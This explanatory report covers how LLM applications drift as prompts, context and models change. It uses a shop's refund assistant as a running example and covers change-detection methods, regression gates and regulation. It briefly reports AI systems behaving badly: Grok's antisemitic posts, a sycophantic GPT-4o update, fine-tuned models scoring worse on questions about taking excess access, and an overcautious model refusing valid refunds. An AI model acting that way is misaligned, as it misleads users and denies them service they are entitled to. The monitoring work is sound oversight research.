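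The two studies differ mainly in how they chose their combinations. Vasileva's software discarded any set that no reply could satisfy, including about 98% of sets of 12, while Anand and Chattaraj combined instructions at random. The shop's prompt is more like a random combination, because nobody checks each new line against the other 39. But random combinations exaggerate the models' weakness. GPT-5-mini followed only 20% of the instructions in sets of 20, but a random 20 out of 22 contain about 12 of the 15 contradictory pairs on average, so no model could have followed every instruction.

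Models have become much better at following simpler instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test that asks for a business report containing up to 500 given words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the 500. In May 2026, Arize, which sells tools for testing AI, reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that newer models included all 500. GPT-5.5 included 99% on lists of up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. This is compatible with Eliav's result, because including a word is one of the easiest instructions to follow. Arize also measured the share of instructions followed, so a report that scored 99% on a list of 5,000 words would still lack 50 of them.

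### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents write standing instructions in files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which the harness adds to the context. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as long-term memory, because they save programmers from repeating the same rules in every session.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether the files help. They gave agents built on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, 138 tasks from 12 software projects. Files written by the projects' own developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Files written by a language model lowered it slightly, which could also be chance. Costs rose by more than 20% on average. The agents followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more. A developer who looked only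 at the success rate would miss these changes in behaviour and cost.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had got worse. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied nothing was wrong. In April, the company blamed three product changes, one of which was an ordinary code bug. None affected the underlying API, so developers who called the same models directly should have noticed no decline.

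On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and a message in the program explained the change. The tests seem to have measured the effect correctly, but the company misjudged how users would weigh quality against speed. It restored the old default on 7 April.

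Engineers introduced the code bug on 26 March while trying to make idle sessions faster to resume. They meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but the code kept clearing earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept editing files without any record of why it had made its previous edits, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and tests of the whole system. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

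Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug, and it appeared only in sessions that users had left idle. Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but they were normal for some users. Willison had 11 of them open when the report came out, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in recent ones.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write too much. The limit allowed 25 words between uses of tools and 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had seen no decline on the evaluations it ran during several weeks of testing. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The report gives no number of test cases or margin of error, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The text between tool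 uses may have helped the model work through the task, since everything it writes later depends on that text. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

Engineers found the harmful line by ablation, which means removing part of a system to see what it contributes. They ran the evaluations with the full prompt, then reran them with one line deleted at a time, restoring each line before deleting the next. If the score rises when a line is deleted, that line was probably harmful.

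For the refund assistant, this would mean testing 40 shortened prompts against the full one, with hundreds of emails for each if the shop wants to detect a difference of 3 points. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 40 harmless lines will produce about two false alarms, so the developer should retest any suspicious line on new emails. Ablation can also miss a fault that has two causes. If "Keep replies under 80 words" and "Be brief" are each enough to make the assistant leave out where the money will go, deleting only one of them won't fix the fault. Testing the deletion of every pair would take another 780 tests. Anthropic says that its length limit did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

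The three problems were also hard to separate because they affected different users at different times. Together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing from normal variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds that Anthropic's staff had been using different versions of the program than its customers were.

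Prompt changes at xAI had public consequences for its chatbot, Grok. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt edit that bypassed its review process, and began to publish Grok's system prompts. In July, Grok wrote antisemitic posts after an update restored old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said that the underlying model had not changed, and that its engineers had found the responsible lines by ablation, which involves removing parts of the instructions and testing the effect.

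### Changes nobody releases

Anthropic's engineers could list their recent changes and undo them. Other parts of the context change simply because people use the tool.

Suppose a customer writes "I'd like to return a lamp", then mentions that it came three weeks ago, and only in a third message says that the box is open. If the assistant has already promised a card refund, that promise is part of the context for its next reply. A test that gives all the facts in one email would not create this situation.

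In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. They split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one piece per message. Average scores were 39% lower than when the models received everything at once, even though the researchers scored each conversation by its best answer. When they put the same pieces into a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the information between messages caused most of the drop.

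Most of the loss was in reliability. The models' best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Setting the temperature to zero reduced this gap from 18 points to 3 for GPT-4o when it received one complete message, but left a gap of about 30 points in conversations. An evaluation using only single emails would therefore underestimate both the assistant's failure rate and its variation between runs.

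Newer models still have the problem. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that the average loss had shrunk only from 39% to 33%. In September, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found losses of 14 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16 for Grok 4.5.

They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies caused its failures. In finished conversations, they replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. Among tasks with a definite right answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some answers would have changed anyway, because outputs vary between runs. But in a check on 40 conversations with one small model, replacing the replies helped much more than just regenerating the answer.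 Earlier replies can therefore help or harm, so a harness that always deleted them would cause new failures.

Models can also get worse at following instructions as a conversation goes on. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark in which conversations last 50 turns. By the end, models' accuracy had fallen by over 11% when following a single instruction and by over 38% when following several at once. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score on real patients' questions fell from 75 to 59 after the first question, though this may be because follow-up questions are harder.

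Tests of opening messages can also rank models misleadingly. In *EUDAIMONIA*, which looks for undesirable behaviour such as flattery, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 came fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in longer conversations. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth on opening messages and fifth in longer conversations. Models don't always do worse when the context changes, however. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 76 of 100 questions about a user's history in every version of the surrounding conversation.

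Length is less of a problem for a refund assistant. Eliav hid facts in an invented encyclopaedia, and all five models found nearly all of them in texts of up to 64,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 found between 67% and 87%, depending on the layout, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found at least 93%. One customer's email and the returns policy should total only a few thousand tokens. Length would become a concern only if the harness added whole product manuals or years of correspondence.

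Some tools also store notes from one conversation and add them to later ones. If a tool records that a customer "was promised a refund", the note could influence its decision about a different order a year later. Eliav cites a study of 38 people by Jain and colleagues (2026), in which models agreed more with a user's earlier views as they accumulated more of that user's conversations and memory.

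With retrieval, the harness searches a collection of documents and adds the passages that seem relevant. Suppose a colleague uploads a leaflet announcing a 60-day limit for Christmas presents. The search may return it in July, and the assistant may apply the wrong limit although nobody has changed its prompt. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found that splitting a question into several messages changed which documents a search returned, even when the meaning stayed the same. Good search results for single questions did not predict good results in conversations.

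A coding agent's instructions can depend on which files it opens. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes several that load extra instruction files when the agent opens a file in a particular folder. Two runs of the same task may therefore follow different instructions if they open different files. One agent, OpenCode, can also load instructions from a web address, where someone else may edit them.

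### Prompts that suit one model

When the shop moves to a new model, it keeps the same 40 instructions, many of which the developer added to correct the old model's tendencies. "Never promise a refund unless you are certain" may have been added because the old model promised refunds too readily. Given the same instruction, a more cautious model might refuse refunds to customers on day 30.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, described this problem when providers were starting to replace models behind the same service. In their case study on detecting toxic comments, a model update could worsen the results and change which prompt was best.

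Current models also respond differently to the same change in a prompt. When Eliav moved 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 6.6 percentage points more of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash followed 8.7 points fewer, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. Writing 40 rules as continuous prose instead of separate lines lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's result by 18 points but changed the other models' results by less than one. Anand and Chattaraj had a model rewrite long lists of instructions as organised checklists. This raised GPT-5-mini's score by 11 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3, but had no reliable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

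These experiments compare different models, and successive versions of one model may be more alike. But Anthropic says that each of its models behaves slightly differently and that it adjusts Claude Code before every release. The length limit was one of those adjustments. Even the company that trained the model misjudged the effect of that one line after weeks of testing, so a shop can't assume its old prompt will suit a new model.

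### Whether a prompt is just code

Tracking changes to a system prompt is not a new problem, because developers can keep the prompt in version control, as they do source code. Version control systems record every edit and who made it, and can restore any earlier version. A shop whose letters got worse in May can look up the edits made that month and reverse them. InfoQ quotes a user who wanted Anthropic to at least tell customers when it changed Claude Code's system prompt. Such a record would make that easy.

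But the record doesn't show what an edit does. If a colleague changes 30 to 31 in the hand-written refund rule, a reviewer can say exactly which customers will get a different answer. A reviewer can't do that for a new 100-word limit in a prompt. Anthropic's engineers knew which line they had added and still missed its effect for weeks. Reviewers of conventional code make mistakes too, as the Claude Code bug shows. Once engineers had found that bug, however, they could see from the code why the model had become forgetful. Engineers can use ablation to find a harmful line in a prompt, but it doesn't show how the line does harm.

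Version control helps much less with memory and conversation history, because the shop can't review a customer's third message before it arrives. The shop can save the full context with every letter, but that helps only after the assistant has replied.

Conventional programs also depend on data that nobody reviews, and a bad data file caused Cloudflare's outage. But the hand-written rule's decision depends only on the delivery date and the item's condition, whatever else is in the order record. In the language-model version, the context includes both the delivery date and a note about the customer's last complaint, and either can affect the decision. The shop can keep the note out of the decision by using ordinary code to decide and the model only to write the letter, but the note can still affect what the letter promises.

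Changes in the context are therefore more frequent than software releases and harder to notice, but often easier to undo than a provider's update. The shop can delete a stored note or start a new conversation. Starting a new conversation works better than correcting the old one. When Laban and colleagues restated all the facts in a final message, GPT-4o's average score rose from 59% to 77%, but it scored 91% when it received the same facts in a single message with no earlier conversation.

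## Detecting behaviour changes and releasing updates under control

A shop can't undo a change to its refund assistant until it knows something has changed. Checking whether a provider still runs the same model is easy, because any request will do and nobody has to judge the reply. Finding out whether a change matters to customers takes much more work, because it requires realistic emails and someone to grade the assistant's replies. An owner can therefore run the first check constantly and save the second for alarms and planned updates.

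### Tracking log-probabilities

Some providers return the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens along with a reply. These can reveal changes that are not visible in the text. If the probability of "approved" falls from 0.88 to 0.80, most replies will still contain "approved", but its log-probability will fall from −0.13 to −0.22.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on this. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the top tokens. They repeat this several times, because rounding makes the values fluctuate even when the model is unchanged. To compare an earlier group of responses with a later one, they average each token's log-probability within each group and calculate

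S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

where a_i and b_i are the earlier and later averages for token i, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared. If a token is missing from a response, they give it the lowest log-probability in that response.

A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain. A program pools all the responses, then repeatedly shuffles them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates S. If the model hasn't changed, the real grouping is equivalent to a random shuffle, so its S should be similar to the shuffled values. If only 3 shuffles in 1,000 give an S at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003.

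The researchers tried the test on 290 altered copies of five small models. They scored it by the probability that an altered copy gets a higher S than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their method scored 0.915 with ten responses in each group. Asking 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and an earlier method that compares longer replies scored 0.670. The new method could detect a single step of further training, but it had more trouble with a popular kind of training that changes the weights very little.

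At GPT-4.1's prices, sampling an endpoint with one request an hour costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer replies. At that rate, collecting ten new responses takes ten hours.

In 2025 the team sampled 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three affected models with public weights. Companies that serve such models ran most of the endpoints, but they also had more suspected changes per endpoint, about 1.1 a year compared with about 0.3 for OpenAI, Azure and xAI combined. An organisation that chooses an open model for its stability should therefore run the model itself, or at least not assume that a host will leave it unchanged.

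The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Setting the alarm

Testing an endpoint every hour means 8,760 tests a year. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be about 438 false alarms even if the endpoint never changes. Nobody would investigate them all, and a real change would be easy to miss among them.

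For live monitoring, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues required much stronger evidence. They compared each run of 24 hourly responses with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average. This rule finds large shifts, whereas the laboratory test could find a single training step, so the 37 changes probably leave out many smaller ones.

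Some of the 37 may also be trivial. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens' text changed, probably because of a superficial change in the software that turns tokens into text.

The team monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints for a combined 6.9 years and found no changes. By the rule of three, this result is still compatible with about one large change per endpoint every 2.3 years.

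This kind of monitoring would also have missed much of the misrouting at Anthropic in August 2025. When a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a monitor that sends one request an hour will encounter it about once every five days, and one odd response barely changes a 24-hour average. The method works best for changes that affect every request.

Many customers can't use a check that relies on log-probabilities, because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

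### Inputs that sit on a border

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without log-probabilities. The method uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or very nearly tied, as the most probable first token.

The two-token formula shows that border inputs are useful because, at very low temperature, they turn a tiny change in the scores into a visible change in the text. Suppose a change to the model raises one token's score by 0.01, and the temperature is 0.001. If the two tokens were tied, the probability of that token jumps from 0.5 to 0.99995. If it already led by 2 points, its probability was practically 1 and stays there. At a temperature of 1, the same change would move the tied token only from 0.5 to 0.5025.

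Exact ties should be extremely rare, but limited numerical precision makes them common enough to find by trial. The researchers sent very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept any that produced different outputs. They then sampled each of these border inputs 50 times to measure its normal mix of tokens. Each later check takes three new samples from each of five border inputs. If the model has changed, one token usually dominates the outputs for a given input.

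Using several prompts matters because each is sampled only three times. An unchanged prompt that is equally likely to produce either of two tokens will produce the same one all three times in a quarter of checks. With five such prompts, this happens for all five in only about one check in 1,000.

On altered copies of nine small models, the method scored 0.90 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best method that needs only text scored 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year.

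The team searched for border inputs on 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one on 76% of them. The share was 78% including models that had to reason before answering. For the live monitoring, the researchers used an earlier, separate set of 53 endpoints, which they checked once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only when the mix of tokens differed strongly from the original for at least four days, after at least four days without such a difference.

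Eight of the 53 endpoints changed. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. The company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters. A customer who watched only for errors might not have noticed. The researchers chose only cheap endpoints, so this rate isn't a good estimate for the expensive models that many businesses use.

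The method requires setting the temperature, which has no effect on some recent hosted models. It would also find no border inputs on a fully deterministic endpoint, but a customer could check such an endpoint for changes by resending an earlier request and seeing whether the reply was identical.

Neither method can distinguish a new model from a new rounding order on the server, or show whether refund letters have got better or worse.

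### Measuring whether the change matters

An evaluation can show whether the tool's behaviour has changed, provided the shop knows how much the score varies when nothing has changed and how large a real change must be for the evaluation to detect it. Kaplan worked out both for tests of undesirable behaviour by calibrating the tests like laboratory instruments.

The calibration starts with a null test, which compares a model with itself. Kaplan had each version of two models answer every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than its task required, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions tested, the number expected by chance.

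To create drift of known strength, Kaplan then trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, the small reasoning model mentioned earlier, on 6,000 answers giving medical advice, varying the harmful share from none to all. Because any further training can alter a model, Kaplan used the copy trained only on correct answers as the baseline. Even training on correct advice lowered Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests by 31 percentage points when its reasoning was off.

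The table shows how the share of acceptable answers to the self-interest questions changed, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the test could detect a drop of about 3 points, so a lack of precision alone doesn't explain the result at 75%. Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. In a separate experiment at 75%, reasoning capped at 256 tokens reduced the drop from 21 points to 5, even though the cap usually cut the reasoning off before it finished.

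The cause is unclear. The model's reasoning was about as acceptable as its answers, so it didn't contain harmful plans that the answers left out. The harmful training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first.

Kaplan tested two open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, caused all the drift deliberately, and did most training runs only once. The study therefore can't show how often providers' updates cause such drift, or whether reasoning hides it as well in larger models. But it gives an owner good reason to test with the reasoning setting customers will get, and to test again if that setting changes.

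A preliminary run also showed that a single overall score can hide a change in one behaviour. The fully harmful training produced no clear change across seven kinds of behaviour combined, although self-interest alone had worsened by about 18 points.

The shop can calibrate its own tests in much the same way. It can run the current assistant twice on the same emails to measure the noise. Then it can plant a fault, for instance by changing 30 days to 28 in the system prompt, and see whether the score falls. Testers of conventional software also do this and call it mutation testing. If none of the test emails arrives on day 29 or 30, the planted fault will go unnoticed, and the shop will learn that its tests don't cover the days when customers are likely to argue.

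### A controlled update of the refund assistant

Suppose the provider announces that it will retire the assistant's snapshot in three months. The shop picks a replacement and pins it by its exact name. It records the system prompt, the harness version, the reasoning setting and the version of the model judge, because a change in any of these could affect the comparison.

The shop also needs a regression set, which might contain 1,000 past emails with decisions that someone has checked against the policy, including every case that led to a complaint. The shop runs both snapshots on these emails over the same few days and compares the decisions email by email.

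| | New snapshot right | New snapshot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot right | 880 | 40 |
| Old snapshot wrong | 50 | 30 |

The success rate rises from 92% to 93%, but this gain is about the size of its standard error, so it is weak evidence that the new snapshot is better. The 90 reversals are more informative. Someone should read the 40 "negative flips", the emails that the old snapshot got right and the new one gets wrong. If 25 of them concern gifts that somebody else opened, the new snapshot has a specific fault.

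The 50 improvements are worth reviewing too. Some may come from a looser reading of the policy that happens to suit these emails. In others, the decision recorded as "right" may have been wrong.

Some of the 90 reversals are not real changes in behaviour. If the old snapshot had disagreed with itself on 45 emails in a null test, roughly half of the reversals could be ordinary variation. The shop can run each reversed email ten more times on both snapshots to see which reversals persist.

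Chishti and colleagues propose that the owner set the rules for releasing an update before seeing the test results. A "production contract" states the behaviour the application needs, with a threshold for each requirement. The owner groups test cases by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately. A "compatibility gate" then holds the update for review if any group misses its threshold. In their example of a tool that writes code, more than 95% of the database programs must pass their tests, every structured output must have a valid format, and no program may fail the security checks.

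For the refund assistant, the shop might set one threshold for ordinary decisions, a stricter one for emails near the 30-day limit, and another for letters that could mislead customers about where their money will go.

A threshold needs enough test cases to be reliable. Suppose a gate requires at least 95 correct decisions on 100 emails. An assistant that is right 96% of the time will fail about 21% of tests, and one that is right only 93% of the time will pass about 29%. If the owner reruns failed tests until the assistant passes, almost any assistant will eventually be admitted.

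The only direct evidence for these gates is a small comparison of Claude models by Chishti and colleagues, who ran it by hand in a web interface that doesn't let a tester pin a snapshot. They chose their thresholds by intuition and call the exercise exploratory. It suggested, as did Kaplan's preliminary run, that separate groups reveal failures that an overall score would hide. But Chishti and colleagues didn't apply a gate to a working product and count the failures it prevented. The better argument for gates is that developers have long used similar ones for conventional software, and that comparing versions before a release takes less work than dealing with failures afterwards.

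If the new snapshot passes, the shop can release it to a few customers first. For a business that receives 100 emails a day, a trial with 5% of customers covers about 35 emails in a week. A fault that spoils one letter in ten has a 97% chance of appearing at least once among them, but a fault that spoils one in a hundred has only a 30% chance. The shop therefore has to rely on the regression set to find slight declines, which a small trial is likely to miss.

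The shop also has to notice a bad letter during the trial. It can read every letter and count how many customers write back confused. Asking customers whether they liked the reply is less reliable, because people can like a bad reply, as the users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did.

The shop should be able to return to the old snapshot for as long as it exists. That means restoring the old system prompt along with the old model, because the developer may have rewritten the prompt to suit the new one. Some effects of the new model will remain after the switch. The letters it wrote will still be in customers' conversations, where the old model will read them as context, and the shop may have to honour refunds promised in them.

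A gate can block an update only if the owner can choose whether to accept it. If the provider changes the model behind a pinned name, customers encounter the new behaviour before any test runs. The shop can then only react, perhaps by switching to another provider's model or passing emails to staff. It needs to test that fallback in advance, or it will replace a model that might have a fault with one that nobody has checked.

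### What ordinary code can still guarantee

Some requirements hold whichever model is running, because the harness enforces them. The model outputs a proposed action, and the harness, which is ordinary code, carries it out only if it meets those requirements.

A valid output format is the simplest case. The harness can require a decision field that contains "REFUND", "CREDIT" or "REFUSE" and reject anything else. This guarantees that the shop never acts on an invalid reply, though the model may still produce one. After three failed attempts, for example, the harness can send the email to a person.

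The code can enforce a hard refund limit in the same way. It should take the price from the order record, never from the model's reply. It should also add up all the refunds for an order, because two refunds of 150 euros for the same item would each fall under a limit of 200 euros if checked separately. Programmers can test these rules with ordinary assertions, and an update to the model doesn't invalidate the results.

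Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend this separation for customer support in general. A system may let an assistant draft an explanation of a refund while forbidding it to issue the money without a separate check. Their argument is conceptual, but it offers a useful way to decide where human approval pays for itself. They calculate the expected cost of a request as

cost = running the model + retries + human review + Σ (probability of a failure × damage it causes)

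Suppose the assistant wrongly grants 2% of refunds, a reviewer catches 80% of these errors, and each review costs 1 euro. Review then saves 1.6% of the refund on average, so it pays for itself on refunds above 62.50 euros. On these figures, the shop's limit of 200 euros would be too high. However, a lower limit might send reviewers more cases than they could read properly, and code can guarantee only that somebody clicked "approve", not that they read the case.

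Abbas and colleagues set a maximum probability for each severe harm, such as disclosing private data, and no gain elsewhere can make up for exceeding that limit. Testing can rarely prove that a probability is very small. But if the harness never gives the assistant other customers' addresses, the assistant can't reveal them, and the shop doesn't have to estimate how often it would.

Code is much worse at controlling what a letter means. The harness can block a 40-euro card refund, but the letter may already have promised one. The shop can reduce this risk by having code write the sentence that states the decision and where the money will go. The model writes the rest of the letter, which could still contradict that sentence.

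### How regulators treat systems that change

Medical regulators faced this problem early because they approve a device in a particular form, and its manufacturer may want to keep improving the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of devices that use AI submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device application, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application each time.

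The plan does not cover every change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission. Because the device manufacturer has to describe each change and its tests in advance, a change that a model provider makes without telling the manufacturer would be hard to fit into such a plan.

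The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and another version in December 2024. The current version dates from 18 August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance doesn't create legally enforceable duties.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. As with the FDA's plans, a provider can avoid a new assessment by having planned changes assessed at the start.

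According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a business that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can become subject to the provider's obligations.

These rules don't apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment to the Act postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one had appeared by October 2026. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

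The refund assistant would probably fall outside these rules, because lamp refunds don't resemble any of the examples of high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, which include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.

For systems that do qualify, the hard part will be deciding when a change in behaviour is substantial. Abraham and Bucknall found that current rules rarely set behavioural thresholds for the terms they use. The Commission has suggested a computing-power threshold for general-purpose models, but it mainly concerns further training. A new system prompt can alter every reply while using almost no computing power.

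They propose three triggers instead. A large change in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift on a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Replacing a component, such as a safety classifier or system prompt, would require a logged disclosure even if nobody had measured an effect. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. A regulator that adopted the drift trigger would face the shop's problem of choosing a threshold that catches real changes without hundreds of false alarms.
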